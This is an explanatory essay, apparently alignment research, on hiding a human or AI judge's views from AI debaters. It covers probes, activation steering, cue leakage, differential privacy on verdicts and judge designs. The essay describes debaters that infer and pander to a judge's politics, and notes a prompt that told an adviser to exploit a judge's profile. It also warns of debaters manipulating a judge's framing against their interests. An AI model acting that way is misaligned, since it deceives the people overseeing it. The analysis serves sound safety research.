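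Probes can also fail on text unlike their training data. Holmov and colleagues trained some probes on prompts in which users stated their traits. For one Llama model, these probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the model's own beliefs about users in natural conversations scored 0.70. A probe for judges' views should likewise be trained on judges' ordinary comments instead of sentences like "I am a conservative".

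The operator also has to look for the right trait. Garg describes tests on a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A simple probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, less often than a program that knew who had placed each disc but ignored later captures. A probe for whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent was right 99% of the time. Similarly, a debater might track whether the judge is on its side without separately representing whether the judge holds view A or view B.

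### Why a represented trait need not be a used one

Finding the judge's view in the activations doesn't show that this view affects the arguments. A model can pick up many facts from a text and use only some of them. In Timoneda's experiment, for instance, assistants could infer a user's ideology, but Gemma refused to take a side on abortion with any user.

A researcher can test whether a debater uses what it infers about the judge by altering the model's activations while leaving the text unchanged. Chen and colleagues did this with questions whose answers might depend on the user. When they shifted the model's representation of a user towards low social class, it stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and said there were none. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) does something similar for politics. It uses tweets by members of the US Congress to find a pattern in Llama 3.1 that separates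 Republican from Democratic text, and shows that strengthening or suppressing this pattern changes what the model writes. If the same intervention changed a debater's speeches, that would be good evidence that the debater can use the judge's politics.

The most accurate probe for a trait may not be the best one for changing it. Chen and colleagues' most accurate gender probe identified gender correctly 94% of the time and changed answers as intended in 80% of tests. Another probe was correct 91% of the time but changed answers as intended in 93% of tests.

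If altering the activations has no effect, the operator may have altered them in the wrong way. Holmov and colleagues tried to change Llama's beliefs about its user. A standard method changed 21% of its answers, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. A method trained to write beliefs back into the model changed 78%. The beliefs could therefore affect the model's answers, but the standard method had mostly failed to change them.

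However, the better method also changed 37% of answers about traits the researchers hadn't meant to alter. If a debater's speech changes after such an intervention, the cause might therefore be a change in its picture of the judge's age or education rather than the judge's politics.

### Testing again with a stronger debater

A debater that passes these tests may not have learned to use the cues yet. The cues are still in the transcript, and a more capable model could find them. The same model could also find them with more training. For example, a debater that ignores a judge's phrasing after 1,000 verdicts may have learned to exploit it after 100,000. The operator should therefore repeat the tests at intervals during training and whenever the model changes.

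A model update can also change which judges a debater adapts to. Timoneda found that, on abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. An operator who tested the newer version only with liberal cues would wrongly conclude that it had stopped adapting to users.

A detected leak remains a concern as debaters improve, but a negative result can become outdated. If a weak classifier can predict judges' views from a transcript, a stronger debater could learn to do so too, so the operator needs to fix the channel. If the classifier finds nothing, a newer one might, so the operator can save the transcripts and test them again later. The guess test can also reuse old transcripts, but the swap and outcome tests need new speeches from the new debater.

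## Whether blinding can be complete, and what it costs

Since no test can prove that nothing leaks, a guarantee has to come from the design of the debate. Blinding hides a judge's view completely only if everything the debater observes is statistically independent of that view. In other words, anything the debater might see must be exactly as probable with an A judge as with a B judge:

P(observation | judge holds A) = P(observation | judge holds B)

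Every likelihood ratio is then 1, and a debater that starts at 60% for view A is still at 60% when the debate ends.

The condition applies to all the observations taken together, because two cues that reveal nothing separately can be revealing as a pair. Suppose that among both A judges and B judges, half ask about freedom and half about fairness, and half question the debater defending the rule and half question its opponent. But A judges always ask the rule's defender about freedom and its opponent about fairness, while B judges do the reverse. Neither the subject nor the choice of debater reveals the judge's view on its own, but together they reveal it with certainty, so an operator who checked each cue separately would miss the leak.

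### Why a useful message leaks

Complete independence conflicts with letting judges raise the concerns that matter most to them. In the assisted-dying example, 10% of A judges and 30% of B judges object to people ending their own lives. If the debaters always recognise this objection when a judge raises it, the messages they see will differ between the two groups as much as the judges' opinions do.

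Vaguer messages shrink the difference. Suppose the debaters detect the objection in 80% of the messages that contain it, and mistakenly read it into 10% of those that don't. They then see it in 17% of messages from A judges and 31% of those from B judges, a gap of 14 percentage points instead of 20. The general rule is:

gap in what debaters see = (correct detections − false detections) × gap in what judges think

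With these figures, the gap is (0.8 − 0.1) × 20 = 14 points. It closes only if A and B judges raise the objection equally often, or if the debaters are equally likely to detect the objection whether or not it is there, in which case they can't learn from the message whether the judge raised it. A judge can therefore safely report a confusing sentence if sentences confuse both groups equally, but can't clearly convey a concern rooted in the view without revealing some evidence of which group they belong to.

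The rule assumes that messages are equally vague for both groups, so an operator who knows the judges' views could get around it by adding the objection to some A debates where the judge didn't raise it. Six of the 60 A judges raise it, so adding it for another 12 would bring their rate up to the B judges' 30%. Every real objection would still reach the debaters, and they would waste time on a false one in only 12 debates out of 100.

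This works in theory for one objection. In practice, the operator would have to know the true rates exactly and balance every combination of objections, follow-up questions and silences in the same way. A judge is also unlikely to follow up on an objection they never made, and a debater could learn to notice the missing follow-up.

The leak can still be small, and it need not expose the judge's name. The objection reveals only about 0.05 bits on average.

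### How weak cues add up

Small leaks matter more when there are several. Suppose a debater sees three cues, each twice as likely to come from a B judge. The odds of B start at 40 to 60, or 0.67, and double three times:

0.67 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 5.33

Seeing all three cues raises the probability of B from 40% to 84%. But if B judges produce each cue two-thirds of the time and A judges one-third of the time, only about 30% of B judges and 4% of A judges will produce all three. The debater can also treat a missing cue as a sign of view A. Across the whole pool, it would guess the view correctly for 74 judges in 100 with three cues to check, compared with 67 with one and 60 with none.

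Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent. If the three always appear together, the second and third add nothing, and the probability of B stays at 57%. Most real cues probably overlap only partly. If the first cue has a ratio of 2 and overlap reduces the second to 1.5 and the third to 1.2, the probability is 71%. A debater that multiplied by 2 each time would estimate 84% and choose the wrong argument more often than it expected.

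Correlation can also make cues more revealing. In the example of freedom and fairness, two cues that were uninformative separately revealed the judge's identity when combined. An operator therefore can't approve a design just because each cue is weak, or reject it by multiplying all the ratios. The outside classifier described earlier gives a better estimate because it uses all the cues together.

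### What outside knowledge can do

What a cue reveals also depends on what the debater already knows. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) studies this problem in statistical databases, which publish facts about a population while protecting the privacy of the people in it. Dalenius proposed in 1977 that such a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this standard.

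Her example is the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality, and someone already knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but anyone who knows it and sees the database can work out Gross's height, even if her own height isn't in the database.

In the proof, someone who knows the data derives a random-looking key from facts that the database will reveal, then uses the key to encrypt a secret. The encrypted secret is useless on its own, but anyone who gets the database's answers can rebuild the key and recover the secret. Adding a little noise to the answers doesn't prevent this, because some methods can rebuild the same key from approximate answers.

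A debater needs the judge's message to argue well, but it is also the party that shouldn't learn the judge's view. Databases have the same problem because, as Dwork points out, the user and the potential intruder are the same person. Encrypted messages avoid it because the recipient has a key that an eavesdropper lacks.

Suppose A and B judges ask about hospice funding equally often, so the question has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose also that the debater has read a staff message saying that the judge who always asks about hospice funding campaigned against assisted dying. The message doesn't reveal who is judging today, but once the hospice question arrives, the debater can be fairly sure that it faces a B judge. To hide the judge's view completely, the operator would need whatever the debater sees to be independent of that view, given everything the debater already knows.

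Dwork's result is less damaging to debate than it may first appear, because it proves that some harmful piece of outside knowledge exists, not that a particular debater has it. Dwork and Naor (2010) give a fuller account of the proof in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. They call their intruder "arguably contrived" and warn against giving up on limiting disclosure. An operator can make a match like the hospice message much less likely by cutting off web access and stored memory, though nobody can list everything a model learned in training.

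The theorem also assumes that the secret is hard to guess beforehand. This assumption fits a name or a detailed profile better than a yes-or-no view, which a debater in the 60/40 pool can already guess correctly 60% of the time.

Dwork and Naor's theorem covers only systems that reveal something useful. It does not apply to a database that publishes nothing, since such a database gives nothing away, or to a judge who sends the debaters nothing.

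### Limiting the leak with differential privacy

Since an absolute guarantee was impossible, Dwork proposed a relative one, called differential privacy. If two databases differ in a single record, any output must be at most e^ε times as probable from one as from the other. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection.

A debate operator could apply this to verdicts. The software would keep the true verdict for the user, but sometimes reverse it at random before reporting it to the debaters. With ε = 0.5, it would report the true verdict 62% of the time:

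e^0.5 ÷ (1 + e^0.5) = 1.65 ÷ 2.65 = 0.62

A report that side A won is then 1.65 times as likely when the judge chose A as when the judge chose B (0.62 ÷ 0.38). One report can therefore shift the debater's odds about the judge's view by at most that factor. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) reviews proofs of such limits, including for an intruder who knows everyone else's data. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) gives a version that holds whatever else the intruder knows, so the protection would still apply if a staff message leaked.

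The shift is often smaller than the limit. In the earlier example of following a rule or making an exception, a verdict against the rule was three times as likely from a B judge. Random reversals reduce that ratio to 1.23 for reported verdicts.

However, the limit loosens with every verdict from the same judge. Each report can shift the odds by a factor of up to 1.65, so ten reports can shift them by up to e^5, or about 148. In the worst case, that would take the probability of B from 40% to 99%. To keep all ten reports within a combined factor of 1.65, the operator would have to set ε to 0.05 for each. The software would then report the truth only 51% of the time, so the debaters would learn almost nothing from each report.

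Even at 62%, the noise shrinks the difference in win rate between a good argument and a bad one to about a quarter of its true size, so training needs about 17 times as many debates to measure that difference equally well. Using each judge only once keeps the shift for that judge within 1.65 but doesn't reduce the number of debates needed.

Protecting totals sacrifices much less accuracy than protecting individual verdicts, though totals are still a poor training signal. Dwork's method adds noise in proportion to the most that one person could change the answer. If each judge gives one verdict, a single judge can change the count of wins by only one, so with ε = 0.5 the typical error is about two verdicts, which hardly matters in a count of 1,000. Randomly reversing individual verdicts instead would widen the margin of error on the win rate from about 3 percentage points to 13.

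With either method, the debaters can still learn which way the pool leans, so base-rate targeting remains possible. Differential privacy allows this by design, since it is meant to release facts about groups while protecting individuals.

An operator who relies on the e^ε limit should also check which version of differential privacy the software uses. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that developers often replace the strict version with looser ones. For one widely used kind of looser guarantee, nobody had previously worked out how far an intruder's beliefs could shift.

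### Four designs compared

The measures covered so far combine into four broad designs. In the first, a new judge reads a finished debate, sends nothing to the debaters and never judges for them again. In the other three, the judge communicates through a fixed form, through free text that software paraphrases, or through raw text under a label that stays the same from debate to debate.

| Design | What leaks about this judge | What is lost |
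|---|---|---|
| Silent fresh judge | Nothing the debaters can use against this judge | The judge's questions, and the savings from using a judge twice |
| Fixed form | Which request or point the judge chose, and any confidence reports | Questions that don't fit the form |
| Paraphrased free text | The judge's topics and objections, with traces of style | Some meaning and emphasis, and the judge's time checking rewrites |
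| Raw text from a returning judge | Style, topics and past verdicts, which the debaters can combine | None of the judge's meaning, but most of the protection from tailoring |

The silent fresh judge comes closest to complete blinding. If the operator draws the judge at random after the last speech, the operator can prove that the debaters learned nothing about the individual, because nothing they saw could depend on a choice that hadn't been made. Outside knowledge helps the debaters only if it is about the whole pool. If the operator trains them on the verdict, they learn from it only after this judge has left.

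Independence stops a debater from improving on its starting estimate, but the debater can still use base rates to write for the pool's majority. If every "fresh" judge is a new copy of one AI model, and the copies all lean the same way on a question, the base rate of that leaning is close to 100%.

The human experiments by Carro and colleagues in 2026 came close to this design. Each person judged only one debate, from a fixed transcript, so that one debate wouldn't influence their answers in the next. This also meant that no judge built up a record. The researchers didn't train the debaters on the verdicts, so the debaters couldn't learn the pool's leanings from them. The team collected 507 human decisions across five experiments, which gives an idea of the recruitment needed, but training a debater could take many thousands of decisions.

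### What a silent judge loses

The best evidence on whether a judge's silence reduces accuracy comes from Khan and colleagues, who found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. This surprised them, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards the points that seem most uncertain. When judges chose the wrong answer, the most common cause was a weak case from the debater on the correct side, usually because it had picked poor quotations.

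The trial debates by Michael and colleagues, in which silent judges left debaters repeating themselves, suggest that silencing the judge does more harm. But those were informal pilots with other problems. The debaters decided together when to stop, and the honest one often stopped too soon because it overestimated how convincing its argument was. A fixed number of rounds would prevent the early stopping but not the judges' basic misunderstandings.

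Withholding the judge's profile also seems to reduce accuracy very little, since the difference was small in the COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

These results come from questions with a known answer, and the debaters in both experiments could cite text as evidence. Blinding could do more harm on value questions, because the debaters have to guess which principles are in dispute. For example, a judge's main worry about assisted dying might be whether people with dementia can consent. If neither debater mentions dementia, the judge has to decide without hearing any argument on that issue.

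An operator could keep the judge silent and still get some of the benefit of questions by having someone else ask them. One person from the pool would read the opening speeches and send questions, and a different person, drawn at random at the end, would give the verdict. Debaters might infer the questioner's view from the questions, but they would learn almost nothing about the judge's. They would still hear a typical reader's concerns. The drawbacks are that each debate needs two people, and that the judge may be confused about something the questioner understood.

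### Questions that depend on who is asking

A stronger objection to strict blinding, raised by Michael and colleagues in 2023, is that some questions have no good answer until the debaters know something about the person asking. In their experiment, even an ambiguous question had an official answer, the one its writer had marked as correct. Questions that members of the public bring to a debate system have no official answer, and the team argued that debaters must then resolve any ambiguity from the judge's situation, reasons for asking, values and goals. The debaters could receive this information in a profile, infer it from cues, or ask for it.

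Suppose someone asks whether their father should move into a care home. The answer depends on his health, what he wants, what the family can afford, and whether they care more about his safety or his independence. Debaters who know none of this can only argue about an average father. Their arguments might be honest and well supported but of no use to the family.

This argument supports giving debaters context much better than it supports letting them infer it from cues. Inference is the least reliable of the three options and the hardest to check, because a debater may guess wrong without anyone noticing. One debater may also be better at it than the other.

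### Giving both sides the same context

The operator can instead decide what context the question needs and give it openly to both debaters. In the care home case, the question might come with this statement: "He is 84, has early dementia and wants to stay at home. We can afford either option, and we put his independence ahead of his safety." The debaters don't need the writer's name, religion or voting record.

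The judge profiles in the COVID-19 experiment disclosed far more than this, including income, ethnicity, religion and yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about the virus. The single-adviser prompt also instructed the adviser to use the profile "to your advantage". This amounts to an instruction to tailor its argument to the judge, whereas a statement of context is meant to settle what the question means.

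Once the question includes the context, someone other than the asker can judge the debate. For example, a stranger from the pool can decide which option better serves a family that puts independence first. The debaters see the same context whoever is judging, so it reveals nothing about the judge. But the judge has to apply someone else's values, which may be difficult, especially for AI judges with the bias towards their own beliefs that Zahraei and colleagues found.

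If the person who asked insists on judging, the statement reveals part of the judge's view, and both debaters may pander to the values it describes. Some of this adaptation is useful, since the family wants to know which option protects his independence. It is harmful if both debaters leave out a serious danger to his safety because they expect the family won't want to hear about it.

People also don't always know which facts matter. Michael and colleagues suggested letting debaters gather information from the judge before committing to an answer. This could help, but a debater could then ask about the judge's religion. They also warned that debaters might persuade a judge to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests. For example, a debater might convince the family that the decision is really about money, then win by arguing about cost.

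The operator can reduce both risks by collecting the debaters' questions before assigning sides, removing any that aren't relevant to the answer, and sending the replies to both debaters. A debater that doesn't yet know which side it will defend can't tell which framing would favour it. This protection doesn't work when debaters choose their own answers, because a debater can plan its answer first and then ask questions that lead towards it.
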